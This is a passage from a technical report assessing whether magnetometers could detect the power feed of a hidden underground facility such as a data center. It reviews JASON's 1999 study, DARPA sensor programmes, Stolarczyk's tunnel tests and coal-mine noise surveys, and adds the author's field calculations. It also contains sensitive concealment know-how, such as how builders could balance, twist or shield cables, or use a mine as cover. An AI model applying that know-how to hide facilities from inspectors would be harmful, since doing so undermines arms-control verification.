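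Pilipenko and colleagues estimate that only 8 to 10 amperes of unbalanced current, over ground with a resistivity of 1,000 ohm-metres, can account for a signal of 1 microvolt per metre at night. The example feed's assumed net current of 8.75 amperes falls within this range, but their model assumes an infinitely long line, and the feed is only a few kilometres long. At the base of the ionosphere, about 80 kilometres up, a 5-kilometre stretch contributes about 3 percent of the field of an infinitely long line. This reduces the signal to roughly 0.03 microvolts per metre, slightly below the best noise level of the Chibis-M satellite after one second, in which it moves more than 7 kilometres.

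A more sensitive antenna would not solve the problem of locating the line. For an altitude of 660 kilometres, the same model places the strongest signal about 250 kilometres from the line, towards the equator, and the shift depends on the slope of the Earth's magnetic field. *Power line harmonic radiation observed by satellite* analyses 88 events in which DEMETER detected harmonics, or higher multiples, of the power frequency. The signals lasted 20 seconds on average, during which the satellite travelled about 156 kilometres. *Conjugate observations of power line harmonic radiation onboard DEMETER* (2023) reports that the satellite also detected harmonics from the Chinese grid in the opposite hemisphere.

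Every line within a few hundred kilometres therefore adds to one reading. Němec and colleagues looked for a drop at weekends, when factories use less power, and found at most a very weak one in Europe. If a fall in demand across a continent barely shows, the change from switching on a 50-megawatt site would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Regardless of demand, the ionosphere also absorbs more of the signal by day and in summer, and magnetic storms strengthen it by driving additional currents through the grid.

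A single line can stand out if it is long and has few neighbours. In *Electromagnetic emissions by ZEVS transmitter and the “Northern transit” power transmission line*, Savelyeva, Pilipenko and colleagues used the Chinese satellite CSES, which flies at about 500 kilometres, to study emissions from the Kola Peninsula in Arctic Russia. Above the Northern Transit line, they measured a 50-hertz magnetic field of 0.5 to 1.5 picotesla. Four years earlier, Pilipenko and colleagues had written that no satellite had yet detected the magnetic part of such emissions.

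A hidden site at the end of a similar line might be detectable in principle. At 132 kilovolts it would draw 219 amperes, and an imbalance of 3 percent would put 6.6 amperes of net current on the whole line, producing a signal of about 0.7 microvolts per metre over resistive ground at night. But the signal would reveal only the line, which could be hundreds of kilometres long, and would not locate the site. If the line ran overhead, ordinary satellite images would show its towers and cleared corridor far more precisely.

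## The JASON study of underground facilities

The longest range claimed for a low-flying power-line sensor, 40 kilometres, comes from the study of underground facilities that Happer and colleagues published in April 1999. They were members of JASON, a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who advise the US government. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, had asked them for new ways to detect hidden bunkers and weapons plants and to work out what went on inside. The 1991 Gulf War had shown that precision weapons could destroy almost any building above ground, and many countries had since moved important sites underground.

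JASON heard briefings from agencies and companies, made rough calculations and added its own ideas. It was more interested in learning the purpose of a known site than in finding an unknown one. Its claims about power lines therefore need some checking before they can support a wide-area search.

### A sensor described in a briefing

The sensor measures all three components of the magnetic field and responds to the net current in a line. Its makers flew it to map large power grids. Its noise is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ tesla per root hertz, about 200 times lower than that of an ordinary fluxgate. It is supposed to resolve 5 metres on the surface from an altitude of 100 metres, and to detect power lines up to 40 kilometres away and down to 100 metres below ground. All these figures come from the briefing, not from a test by JASON, and Happer and colleagues do not give the line current, type of ground or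 averaging time behind them.

The 5-metre figure probably describes how accurately the sensor locates one isolated line. It can hardly be the distance at which the sensor separates two neighbouring lines, because from 100 metres up, the peak from a single net current is about 350 metres wide at half its height. Locating one line to within 5 metres is believable. If an aircraft moves 5 metres sideways from directly above the line, the direction of the field turns by about 3 degrees. A three-component sensor can easily measure this change if the crew knows the aircraft's roll to within a degree or so.

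The depth limit of 100 metres looks cautious. If the 33-kilovolt feed of the 50-megawatt example lies 100 metres underground and the aircraft flies 100 metres above the surface, the balanced current produces about 0.5 nanotesla at the aircraft and the 1 percent net current produces about 8 nanotesla. Even the weaker field is 10,000 times the sensor's noise after one second, and 100 metres of ordinary rock absorbs little of a 50-hertz field. Something other than sensor noise must explain the limit, perhaps interference from other lines or a much smaller current in the lines the briefers had in mind.

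The study's summary table gives a standoff distance of only about 100 metres for power lines, 1/400 of the briefing's 40 kilometres. The shorter distance may be for measuring a line's current and voltage, which requires a sensor close to the line, and the longer one for detecting that a line exists.

### Testing the 40-kilometre figure

The single-wire law overstates the field at 40 kilometres. It gives 5 picotesla for each ampere of net current, so only 0.05 amperes would produce a signal five times the sensor's noise after one second. But the current returns through the earth at a depth of about 930 metres in average damp ground, and at distances far greater than that depth, the fields of the two currents largely cancel. A short feed produces an even weaker field. The next table gives the author's calculation for a power frequency of 50 hertz.

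| Source, 40 km away | Field per ampere of net current | Net current needed, 1 s of averaging | Net current needed, 100 s of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long line, no return current | 5 pT | 0.05 A | 0.005 A |
| Long line, ground of 1,000 ohm-metres | 0.37 pT | 0.7 A | 0.07 A |
| Long line, ground of 100 ohm-metres | 0.12 pT | 2.1 A | 0.2 A |
| Long line, ground of 10 ohm-metres | 0.04 pT | 6.8 A | 0.7 A |
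| 5 km feed, ground of 100 ohm-metres | 0.007 pT | 34 A | 3.4 A |

The briefing's claim is reasonable for a transmission line. In the worked estimate, an assumed net current of 15 amperes on an ordinary overhead line produces 1.7 picotesla at 40 kilometres in average damp earth, which is 35 times the sensor's noise after one second of measurement. However, the aircraft would have to be very steady, because if the sensor rocks by a billionth of a radian at the power frequency, the Earth's field creates a false signal as large as the noise.

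The hidden feed, 5 kilometres long with a net current of 8.75 amperes, is a much weaker source. At 40 kilometres it produces 0.064 picotesla, barely more than the sensor's noise after one second of averaging. Averaging for 100 seconds would raise the signal to 13 times the noise. An aircraft at survey speed covers about 3.5 kilometres in that time, but its distance from the feed need not change much. So the sensor's own noise does not rule out detection even at this range.

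But the sensor also detects fields from other sources. A circle with a radius of 40 kilometres covers about 5,000 square kilometres, and in most countries it would contain towns, substations and many power lines. A village cable 1 kilometre long that carries 1 ampere of net current produces about 0.7 picotesla at 5 kilometres, eleven times as much as the hidden feed produces at 40 kilometres. At equal distances, the overhead line with 15 amperes produces 27 times as much as the feed.

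The methods for separating a feed from its surroundings mostly fail at such a range. Two sensors 100 metres apart would record fields from the feed that differ by less than 1 percent, or about 0.0005 picotesla, and it would take six hours of averaging to reduce their combined noise to that level. The field's direction is little help in estimating distance, because far from a long line the return current leaves the field almost horizontal, tilted by only about 1 degree. A searcher could tell roughly which way the strongest line runs, but not how far away it is. A complete shutdown of the site would change the reading by at most 0.064 picotesla, far less than ordinary changes in the region's demand would.

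At 40 kilometres, the sensor could show that a region has a power grid, which a searcher would normally know already. It could pick out a hidden feed from that distance only if the area had almost no other lines, including the one that supplies the feed.

### Finding the line and then monitoring it

Happer and colleagues proposed using power lines in two steps. The first is to map the lines around a suspected site and identify the substations that supply it, using a sensor that they thought a drone or land vehicle could carry. The second is to leave a small sensor near the supply line to record its current over time. The record would show when the site is busy, and distortions in the waveform would give some indication of the equipment inside, such as rectifiers.

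Monitoring is technically the easier step. Ten metres from the example feed, a 1 percent change in the site's load changes the balanced current's field by about 2 nanotesla, which is 200 times the noise of an ordinary fluxgate after one second. Clutter also matters less because the feed is the strongest source nearby. But monitoring requires access. Treaty inspectors could openly install a meter at the substation and get a better record than any magnetometer would provide. Without such access, somebody would have to identify the right line in another country and then get close to it.

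JASON suggested two ways to monitor power lines that nobody can approach, both from 100 kilometres or more away. One uses the radio noise from corona discharge, the faint electrical breakdown of air around high-voltage wires. The other uses radar to detect the vibration that magnetic forces cause in cables and towers, perhaps 0.01 to 1 millimetre. JASON warned that it would take considerable work to show that either idea is feasible. Neither would help with a buried feed, because solid insulation surrounds its conductors and the ground hides any movement from radar.

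### Magnetic fields from machinery

The study analyses the machinery inside a facility separately from its power lines. Happer and colleagues dismissed searching for static magnetic anomalies because variations in the geology would hide them, and considered the alternating fields of motors and electrical equipment instead. Their reference source was a magnetic dipole of 1 ampere-square-metre, which produces a field of 10⁻¹⁶ tesla (0.0001 picotesla) at a distance of 1 kilometre. They believed commercial induction coils could detect this field in about 100 seconds.

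That was optimistic, because it requires a coil with noise of 0.001 picotesla per root hertz, fifty times lower than that of the airborne sensor in the same study. Ganguly's coils, built at about the same time, had a hundred times the required noise at 1 hertz. A large coil might come close to the requirement at 50 hertz. The airborne sensor would need almost three days of averaging.

A real machine hall should be a much stronger source than the reference dipole. The transformer in the worked estimate, for example, is 10,000 times as strong. The hall's total field depends less on the number of such sources than on how much their fields cancel. Two identical machines 20 metres apart whose fields oppose each other leave only about 6 percent of one machine's field at a kilometre. The remaining field is that of a quadrupole and falls with the fourth power of distance. JASON expected any significant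 dipole part to dominate at that range, but had no measurements of a real facility to confirm this. A builder could also shield the equipment or the whole structure.

JASON considered natural noise to limit detection more than the coil did, and hoped to reduce it by measuring only the vertical field or by looking for fields that rotate. The second idea was more speculative because Happer and colleagues knew of no data on whether natural noise rotates.

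Measuring the vertical field also suppresses the fields of distant power lines, a further advantage that they did not mention. In the simple earth-return model for average damp ground, the vertical part makes up 68 percent of a net current's field at 1 kilometre, 14 percent at 6.4 kilometres and 2 percent at 40 kilometres. With the example feed at 1 kilometre and the overhead line with 15 amperes of net current at 6.4 kilometres, the feed's total field is about 18 times as strong as the line's, but its vertical field is about 84 times as strong. Hills and uneven ground would tilt the distant field and reduce this gain. A vertical coil also does not suppress the field of a power line that is as close as the feed.

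Looking for rotation works less well for finding a feed. The balanced current in a triangle of cables produces a rotating field, but beyond a few tens of metres the net current's field is stronger. Within a few hundred metres of the cable, the net current's field swings back and forth along a fixed line, as natural noise is supposed to do. A searcher who kept only the rotating part would therefore discard the feed's strongest signal and keep the rotating fields of other people's motors and three-phase cables.

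The argument about noise has a larger gap. JASON's graph of natural noise includes spikes from power lines, but JASON sets them aside and considers the noise between them. A facility's field is likely to be strongest at the same frequencies as those spikes, where the clutter is also strongest. Interference is lower between the spikes, but the facility's signal there comes mostly from rotating machines such as pumps and fans and is probably much weaker.

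### The measurements that JASON wanted

JASON recommended starting with ordinary commercial machinery of the kinds an underground site would use, and measuring how strong its fields are and how they fall with distance. If the fields looked strong enough to detect from afar, the next step would be to measure natural noise at different frequencies and polarisations. Happer and colleagues also asked for a catalogue of the frequencies that pumps, centrifuges and generators produce, both in steady operation and when starting up, and for an attempt to cancel noise using several widely spaced sensors.

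Earlier JASON work had apparently not filled these gaps. The 1999 analysis of machinery summarises and extends a 1995 report that Lewis and others wrote for JASON (JSR-93-140). No public copy of that report seems to exist, but it presumably lacked these basic measurements, since Happer's group asked for them. Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain (1980), in *Tunnel Detection*, studied how to find North Korean tunnels under the border with South Korea by sending radio and seismic waves between boreholes. One of the tunnels, 50 to 100 metres down in granite, had electrical lines for lighting and power. *Tunnel Detection* mentions these lines but does not discuss whether their magnetic field could reveal the tunnel, nor does it cover sensors or background noise.

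Around 1999, the US Air Force was already paying contractors to study how to detect underground structures at low frequencies. This work produced Ganguly's report and Stolarczyk's *Detection and Imaging of Underground Structures by Exploiting ELF/VLF Radiowaves* (2000). DARPA then began a larger programme. Its *Counter Underground Facilities (CUGF) Unattended Ground Sensor System and Innovative Technology Initiatives* (2002) invited companies and researchers to propose sensors that could be left in the ground near a facility.

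In a 2004 talk for DARPA, *Counter Underground Facilities*, Duckworth described the progress since then. He said the agency's studies had proved that sound, ground vibration and electromagnetic fields from underground facilities could give key information about their function and level of activity. A prototype network of ground sensors was nearly ready for a demonstration. Environmental clutter, rather than wind or the sensors' own noise, limited what the best of these sensors could detect. This supports JASON's view that better instruments would not solve the problem, although Duckworth did not separate natural noise from the fields of other electrical equipment.

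In the network shown in Duckworth's slides, a magnetic sensor served as a reference for the 60-hertz cycle, and a computer calculated the strength and phase of each signal relative to it. The diagram also has a filter at 60 hertz plus a second frequency, labelled FR. The label is not explained, but it may stand for a machine's rate of rotation, since motors produce weak fields offset from the supply frequency by that rate. If so, DARPA was also looking for signals away from the 60-hertz spike, where other customers' supplies interfere less.

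JASON's question about the shape of a facility's field remained unanswered. DARPA wanted to calculate a tunnel's position from magnetic readings taken above it, using a simple model of the tunnel's wiring. Duckworth admitted that the real wiring was "a hairy mess of equipment and tangled runs and drops", and asked his audience for ideas. A simple model can fit the readings and still put the tunnel in the wrong place. The power feed is easier to model because it is a single line for most of its length.

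By 2007, somebody had evidently made at least some of the measurements that JASON had asked for. According to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2007), the programme had begun by developing validated models of the signals from underground facilities, including electromagnetic ones. Validating such models requires measurements at real or substitute facilities. DARPA had also demonstrated the ground network and passed its technology to the Army, the Air Force and two defence agencies. But the document gives no field strengths, frequencies or detection distances, so outsiders cannot use this work to check either the 40-kilometre figure or the estimate for machinery.

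DARPA also tried to put the sensors on aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA seeking sensors to detect hidden facilities* reported that the agency wanted an airborne package that could detect power infrastructure and hidden sites in both cities and the countryside. The project's name, the Low-Altitude Airborne Sensor System, suggests that DARPA did not expect the sensors to work from 40 kilometres away. The *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2008) records that contractors tested a prototype with electromagnetic and acoustic sensors on a drone in the 2007 budget year. They had to find ways to isolate the magnetometer from the drone's vibration and electrical interference. DARPA planned to demonstrate the system over a relevant facility in 2009.

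DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) does not mention that demonstration. The project's listed achievements for 2009 all concern gravity sensors, as do most of the plans for the next two years. Spending on the project fell from $12.2 million in 2009 to an estimated $3.5 million in 2010, and the date for handing the technology to military users was pushed back from 2009 to 2013. A related project, which transmitted its own electromagnetic signals into the ground from the air, had difficulties partly because its sensors were too noisy.

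DARPA gave no reason for the change. The magnetic sensors may have performed badly in flight, or the agency may have considered that part of the work finished. It may also have continued the work in secret. The same budget document shows a new classified project within DARPA's sensor programme, with an estimated 39 million dollars for 2010.

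## Field tests above tunnels and working mines

DARPA published hardly any measurements from its programme. The US Air Force released more from its own research of 1998 to 2000, in which one contractor tested his equipment above four sites. Engineers also took measurements at coal mines to find out how much electrical noise a radio for trapped miners would have to overcome. Both sets of results help to show whether a power feed is easier to detect than the cavern it supplies, although neither group was looking for a feed.

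### The signs of a tunnel in use

The demonstration named in the title of Ganguly's January 1999 report was still only planned when he wrote it. He surveyed sensors and listed what a tunnel in use might emit, including 50- and 60-hertz fields from power cords, generators and other machines; emissions from engines, drills, air circulators and refrigerators; and leakage from telephones and radios. He advised concentrating on the lowest frequencies because the field has to pass through the ground above. The only range he gives for such emissions is for ignition noise from cars, which his company had detected from up to a few hundred feet away.

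Ganguly thought a broad search from a distance would be "extremely difficult", because even the best detection would probably work only at distances up to one wavelength of the field used to probe the ground. He presumably meant the wavelength in the ground, which is about six times the skin depth. In ground with a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres, it is roughly 440 metres at 5 kilohertz, near the top of the frequency range he considered practical for most targets, and 4.4 kilometres at 50 hertz.

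He was more hopeful about steel, which distorts the Earth's steady field. His company had detected a steel rod 1.8 metres long and 2.5 centimetres thick, weighing about 7 kilograms, from 21 metres away. Because the distortion falls with the cube of distance, about 20 tonnes of similar rods would produce the same signal at 300 metres. A large machine hall contains much more steel than that, but racks and reinforcement magnetise less readily than long thin rods. A searcher would also have to distinguish the steel's weak, steady anomaly from those of the surrounding rock, which is why JASON had dismissed the idea.

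### Currents induced from outside

Stolarczyk, whose company developed radio equipment for mines, transmitted a radio wave of 10 or 52.5 kilohertz and looked for its effect on metal, rather than relying on a tunnel's own emissions. Mines almost always contain long conductors, such as power and telephone cables, rails, compressed-air pipes and the wire spirals in ventilation tubes. The part of the wave's electric field that points along a conductor drives a current through it. In a process called re-radiation, this current produces a secondary field that a receiver on the surface can detect.

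For a long, thin conductor, the induced current is

I ≈ 2πE / (ωμ |ln(ka)|)

where E is the electric field along the conductor, ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of the ground, a is the conductor's radius, and k is about 1.4 divided by the skin depth. A lower frequency induces more current for the same electric field. But a small loop transmitter produces a weaker electric field at lower frequencies, so the best choice lies somewhere in between.

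Close to the conductor, the secondary field is inversely proportional to distance, like the field of a feed's net current. Farther away than the skin depth, it falls roughly as

B ∝ exp(−r/δ) / √r

where r is the distance and δ the skin depth. In ground of 100 ohm-metres, the skin depth is 50 metres at 10 kilohertz and 22 metres at 52.5 kilohertz, compared with about 700 metres at 50 hertz. The method therefore has a much shorter reach through the ground than the power-frequency field does.

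The great advantage of using an outside wave is that it could reveal a feed whose own field cancels. The wave drives current in the same direction through all of the cable's conductors, including the sheath and armour, and these currents add up however well the builder has twisted the cores or balanced the phases. The method could also find a feed that carries no load.

Earthing the sheath at one end only blocks stray current at 50 hertz but would do little to block it at higher frequencies. The cable's plastic jacket acts as a capacitor between the sheath and the soil, which passes high frequencies more easily than low ones. For 500 metres of cable 10 centimetres thick with a 4-millimetre jacket, the author calculates an impedance of about 4,000 ohms at 50 hertz but only 20 ohms at 10 kilohertz.

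Stolarczyk cites theoretical work in which a 50-kilohertz current in a tunnel conductor weakens by less than 1 decibel (about a tenth) per kilometre. Switches and transformers weaken the signal, but an open switch does not stop the current, because the tunnel's earthing conductors continue past it.

The main difficulty is that the receiver also picks up the transmitter directly, and much more strongly than the cable. Stolarczyk therefore used a gradiometer, which measures how a field differs between two points. It had two coils on ferrite rods, about 3 metres apart, connected so that one signal was subtracted from the other. This removed most of the transmitter's field but not that of a nearby cable. In one calculation he cites, passing a conductor changes the total field by only a few percent but the difference by tens of percent. A third coil picked up the transmitted wave and synchronised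 the receiver with it, so that the receiver could reject nearly all other frequencies. An earlier version had needed a cable between the transmitter and the receiver.

Directly above a conductor, the two coils receive equal signals and the reading drops to a minimum, with a peak on either side. If the coils are much closer together than the conductor is deep, the single-wire law gives

D = (√3 / 2) × S

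where D is the depth and S the distance between the peaks. Stolarczyk quotes the same formula from work at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### Four test sites

Stolarczyk began with simple targets at the Whittington Center, a shooting range in New Mexico. He buried a wire nearly 300 metres long at a depth of 1.2 metres, earthed it at both ends and placed the transmitter 30 metres from the receiver's path. The peaks in his readings were 1.2 metres apart, matching the wire's depth, so he considered the depth measurement successful. The match may be a coincidence, since he took readings every 0.6 metres with coils 3 metres apart. By the author's calculation, coils that far apart should produce peaks about 3 metres apart over such a shallow wire.

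He also tested an overhead power line with wires 7.6 and 8.8 metres above the ground. It produced the same pattern, with peaks nearly 9 metres apart. The pattern therefore shows how far away a conductor is, but not whether it is above or below the instrument.

A more realistic test took place at Otay Mesa, near San Diego, where smugglers had dug a tunnel under the border from Mexico to an unfinished cannery. The tunnel was about 1.2 metres high and had a three-phase power cable along one wall. Stolarczyk's team walked over it in January 1999 and saw the response immediately, without processing the data. The table compares the tunnel's mapped depth with the depths estimated from the peaks on either side, for seven passes from north to south.

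| Pass | Mapped depth | Estimates from the two peaks | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4–12.2 m | 13.1 m and 13.7 m | 19% |
| 2 | 11.3–12.5 m | 12.2 m and 14.6 m | 13% |
| 3 | 11.6–12.8 m | 13.4 m and 15.2 m | 18% |
| 4 | 13.1–14.3 m | 14.9 m and 14.9 m | 9% |
| 5 | 14.3–15.5 m | 19.5 m and 19.5 m | 31% |
| 6 | 14.6–15.8 m | 15.8 m and 15.2 m | 2% |
| 7 | 14.9–16.2 m | 15.2 m and 15.8 m | 0% |

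All the depth errors were overestimates. The fifth and sixth passes were only about 15 metres apart, yet the error fell from 31 to 2 percent, so a single pass is not enough to measure depth reliably. The location measurements were more reliable. Based on the numbered markers along the tunnel, the transmitter was up to about 270 metres away on one pass, which suggests that the cable carried the induced current well beyond the area around the transmitter.

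The power cable was probably essential to this result. Mackie (1999), in *Imaging of Underground Structure Using HAARP*, calculated how well surface measurements could detect a tunnel by its effect on the ground's electrical resistance. He found that the tunnel could be no deeper than about three times its diameter, and that even this was hard to achieve in real ground. The depth of the Otay Mesa tunnel was roughly 9 to 13 times its height. By Mackie's rule, a hall 20 metres across would be undetectable below about 60 metres, but its power cable might come close to the surface somewhere along its route.

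The tests at Otay Mesa may also have produced a false alarm. Informants had told the US Border Patrol of other tunnels, and a pass between the border fences gave a response that suggested one 15 to 18 metres deep. Drilling did not hit a tunnel, although it brought up signs of a cement layer. Stolarczyk thought the smugglers might have filled the tunnel in. Another buried conductor might also have caused the response.

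The two Alaskan tests, in October 1999, were less like a search because the team put the transmitter at the tunnel entrance, next to the power cables. At the Silver Fox Mine, which the University of Alaska uses for teaching, the entrance tunnel contained a power cable, a steel pipe and rails. The gradiometer showed the expected minimum above the tunnel. On another survey line, the team connected the coils so that their signals added, and found a single peak instead.

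At the US Army's Permafrost Tunnel, a power cable on the surface spoiled most of the results. The team crossed the site along five lines. On one, a minimum appeared directly over the main tunnel, but the cable 3 metres to the side produced a stronger response. On two others, the cable's signal masked the main tunnel's, although a side tunnel farther away was still detectable. The cable's signal also dominated the fourth line. The fifth ran beyond the end of the tunnel, where the tunnel's signal had disappeared but the cable and a shaft still produced an anomaly.

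Stolarczyk reports signal sizes only in millivolts after amplification, on scales of up to 3,000 millivolts. The amplifier settings differed between sites, so the readings can't be compared or converted into tesla. The tests show that the instrument could locate known conductors, but they don't show its maximum range.

### Getting close enough

Sandia National Laboratories had tested a similar method with the transmitter farther from the target. *An Electromagnetic Induction Method for Underground Target Detection and Characterization* (Bartel and Cress, 1997) describes a transmitter loop of 125 by 100 metres, laid out 200 metres from an old underground chamber at the Nevada Test Site. The chamber had steel ribs and a reinforced concrete floor, and its roof was about 5 metres down. The method detected this chamber and the Yucca Mountain tunnel, about 30 metres down. Another electromagnetic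 instrument, the GEM-2, detected the chamber but missed the tunnel.

Surface cables interfered with the measurements here as well. Bartel and Cress reduced the interference using migration, which calculates the field at greater depths and filters out the fine detail from shallow metal. The migrated data still showed the chamber, but not its shape or exact depth. They judged the method useful for areas of several square kilometres if searchers could get within a few hundred feet of the suspected site. At that stage, they thought it was probably limited to open searches, such as United Nations inspections in Iraq.

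A distant transmitter might remove part of this restriction. HAARP, near Gakona in Alaska, uses powerful radio beams to vary a natural electric current in the upper atmosphere, making the current act as a huge low-frequency antenna. Stolarczyk expected it to produce a field of about 1 picotesla at 10 kilohertz. But Mackie wrote that HAARP's signals could at that time be observed only near the facility, and that a similar transmitter had been of limited use in a test at Silver Fox.

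Naval transmitters, which send messages to submarines, were already much stronger. Stolarczyk mentions one in Washington State with an output of 230 kilowatts, whose electric field measured 2.6 millivolts per metre at the Nevada Test Site. That field is mostly vertical, and a horizontal cable responds only to the small horizontal part. Assuming a frequency of 25 kilohertz and a ground resistivity of 100 ohm-metres, Stolarczyk calculates that the horizontal part would drive about 0.16 milliamperes through a shallow cable 10 centimetres thick. Ten metres away, the cable's secondary field would be about 3 picotesla, compared with 9 picotesla for the transmitter's own wave.

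This is a usable signal, because Stolarczyk puts the natural noise near 9 kilohertz at only 0.02 picotesla per root hertz. If the same cable lay 50 metres down, absorption on the way in and out would leave less than 0.1 picotesla at the surface. The calculation also assumes that the cable points towards the transmitter. A cable at right angles to that direction would hardly respond, so a searcher would need transmitters in different directions. The searcher would also have to bring the receiver close to the cable. For places where access was impossible, Stolarczyk proposed dropping receivers from aircraft shortly before or during an attack, which would not help treaty inspectors.

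Inspectors who could walk around a suspected site would have a much easier task, because they could carry both the transmitter and the receiver. They could look for a feed that was idle or too well balanced for an ordinary cable locator to detect. But they would also pick up water pipes, fences and disused cables, which an instrument tuned to the power frequency mostly does not. The active method would therefore work best in open country, or after a passive survey had accounted for the live cables.

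### Noise above working coal mines

Coal mines could be used to test the passive method because they contain a lot of electrical machinery under a known thickness of rock. In the early 1970s, the US Bureau of Mines paid several laboratories to measure magnetic and electric noise in and above the mines. The Bureau wanted a radio that could reach trapped miners through the ground. Such a radio has to use low frequencies, where electrical equipment produces a lot of noise.

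The laboratories found that harmonics of 60 and 360 hertz dominated the noise around mines. The 360-hertz series probably came from the rectifiers that supplied direct current to the mines' electric railways, since rectifiers of this kind produce a ripple at six times the power frequency. The mines' electrical systems resembled a data center's in some respects. *Electromagnetic Noise In McElroy Mine* (Kanda, Adams and Bensema, 1974) reports measurements in and above a West Virginia mine whose machinery ran on 300 volts of direct current and 480 volts of alternating current. At 480 volts, a megawatt requires about 1,200 amperes in each phase, not much less than the same load requires in a machine hall at 400 volts.

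The early data are a poor guide to how much electromagnetic noise underground machinery adds at the surface. *An Assessment of Electromagnetic Noise Measurements Taken by Bureau of Mines Contractors* (1972), by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, reviewed the work of five contractors and found problems with most of it. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences had made nearly all its measurements away from mines. Westinghouse had mostly measured in quiet places and at quiet times, when the machinery was off. West Virginia University had measured only above 2 kilohertz and had not calibrated its instruments in absolute terms.

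The reviewers had most confidence in the National Bureau of Standards team, which recorded calibrated waveforms at three Colorado mines. But even this team usually made its surface recordings within about 30 metres of a power line. Neither it nor the Westinghouse team tried to match surface noise with activity underground, so a strong 60-hertz reading above a mine could come entirely from the overhead line that supplies it.

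Only the Colorado School of Mines had measured extensively above the places where miners were cutting coal. Its team took readings every hour, in some cases over a full day, at mines in Colorado, Illinois and West Virginia. These are the best early data on daily variation, but the reviewers at Arthur D. Little expected them to yield only order-of-magnitude estimates. The team had divided the spectrum into broad bands that could each contain several harmonics. Its charts of noise by hour and frequency, which the reviewers called misleading, interpolated between just 48 points, taken every four hours in eight bands.

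The reviewers also objected to the antenna, a loop of wire about 300 metres around that averaged the field over a large area. The averaging matters for a miner's portable radio, but less for someone looking for a deep source, whose field changes slowly from place to place. The unit was another problem, because the team reported how fast the field changed, in gammas (nanotesla) per second, instead of its strength. Where a single harmonic dominates a band, dividing the reported value by 2π times the harmonic's frequency gives the strength. At 60 hertz, a peak of 1 gamma per second corresponds to about 2.7 picotesla. This conversion doesn't remove the uncertainty in the antenna's calibration.

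Later measurements left out the frequencies that matter most for finding a power feed. Yan, Waynert and colleagues, in *Statistical Analysis and Modeling of VLF/ELF Noise in Coal Mines*, mention a Bureau of Mines survey above 27 mines at 630, 1,050, 1,950 and 3,030 hertz. Each of these lies exactly halfway between two multiples of 60 hertz, which suits a radio signal but not a search for power-supply harmonics. The calibrated spectra of Bensema and Adams (1973), in *Spectrum Measurements Of Electromagnetic-Noise In Coal Mines*, begin at 100 hertz and so omit the power frequency.

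Adams, Bensema and Tomoeda (1974), in *Surface Magnetic Field Noise Measurements at Geneva Mine*, recorded the noise on mountainous ground in Utah, 350 to 488 metres above emergency beacons in the mine, with no power lines for several miles. They took the measurements on a single day to get a background level for locating the beacons. The site would also have been good for a direct test that compared the field with the mine's machinery running and with it switched off.

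Yan and colleagues followed up in 2012 and 2013 with measurements at two working mines. The underground test location was beneath 113 to 119 metres of ground at the mine in West Virginia and 213 to 229 metres at the one in Pennsylvania. Both mines had more noise on the surface than underground. The researchers show the noise levels only as graphs, and mainly analyse how irregular the noise was. In West Virginia, sharp pulses contained about nine times as much energy as the steady background on the surface, but only about 1.5 times as much underground. In Pennsylvania, the ratio was about 16 on the surface and 8 underground, where the sensor was closer to the mining machinery.

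The surface and underground recordings showed no correlation, but the team made them on different dates, so this doesn't show whether the mine's field reached the surface. Even simultaneous recordings would not be enough by themselves, because 60-hertz signals from different equipment on the same grid would also match. Comparing slower changes, such as the drop in load at the end of a shift, would be more informative.

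Zhou and Srednicki (2022), in *A New Apparatus to Measure ELF/VLF Electromagnetic Noise in Coal Mines*, made 20-minute recordings at four places at one working mine. The noise was strongest directly below the motor of a ventilation fan on the surface, followed by the area around the production hoist. It was weakest in a tunnel with no major equipment nearby, which was quieter even than an open field on the surface. At the fan, 60 hertz and its harmonics stood out even though the instrument was designed to weaken the 60-hertz signal to avoid overloading. Levels varied considerably within the 20 minutes, so a brief recording could miss both the quietest and the noisiest periods.

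### From a coal mine to a machine hall

The quiet tunnel suggests that the fields of individual machines do not reach far, even inside a mine with heavy electrical equipment. Most of each machine's field probably cancels within a short distance, as a transformer's does. The rock is not the reason, because Westinghouse noticed that 60-hertz fields from lines on the surface reached the mine below.

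None of these surveys isolates the field of underground machinery, so the author has calculated the field that two typical sources would produce at the surface. The depths are roughly those of the mines that Yan and colleagues studied, and the transformer is the one assumed in the worked estimate. The figures ignore absorption, which would reduce them by about 15 to 30 percent in ground with a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres.

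| Source | 116 m below the surface | 221 m below the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Long cable with a net current of 1 A | 1.7 nT | 0.9 nT |
| Transformer | 0.6 nT | 0.09 nT |

A fluxgate could measure any of these fields within seconds, but a searcher would first have to rule out power lines on the surface as the source. The load current of an average British transmission line still produces 1.7 nanotesla at about 900 metres and 0.09 nanotesla at almost 4 kilometres.

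Per megawatt, a mine probably produces a stronger magnetic field than a data center. Its cables follow the tunnels for long distances, so any net current acts like the current in a long wire. An electric railway produces an even stronger field, because its current does not cancel as a three-phase supply's does. Stolarczyk adds that mines in poorer countries often run three separate conductors along the tunnel wall because three-phase cable is too expensive. The wider spacing strengthens the field of the balanced current. A data center has short busbars and compact cables, and its builder could arrange them so that their fields cancel.

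A large data center may concentrate far more power in one place than a mine does. A few megawatts of mining machinery could be spread over kilometres of tunnels, while 50 megawatts of computers might occupy a single hall. Mining machines also start, stop and move about, which produces irregular bursts that a searcher could recognise, whereas transformers and servers stay in place and may run steadily.

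The fan measurement may be the most useful clue for a searcher. An underground data center needs pumps or fans for cooling, and those near a tunnel entrance would be much closer to a sensor than the servers are. Their cables would also run close to the surface for at least part of the way. But a working mine has the same equipment, so a state that put its servers in one would have an ordinary explanation to give inspectors for the fans, the power feed and the magnetic noise.

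## Power supply as a clue to hidden uranium enrichment plants

States have tried to hide large electrical loads before. A uranium enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the natural 0.7 percent to the few percent that most power reactors need, or to the roughly 90 percent suitable for a bomb. The older methods use enormous amounts of electricity, so a country that wants to keep such a plant secret has to consider how to hide its power supply as well as its buildings. Published accounts of three cases, in the Soviet Urals, Iraq and Iran, describe the electricity supply in some detail. None of them mentions a magnetometer, so we can only judge whether one would have helped detect the plants from the layout of each supply.

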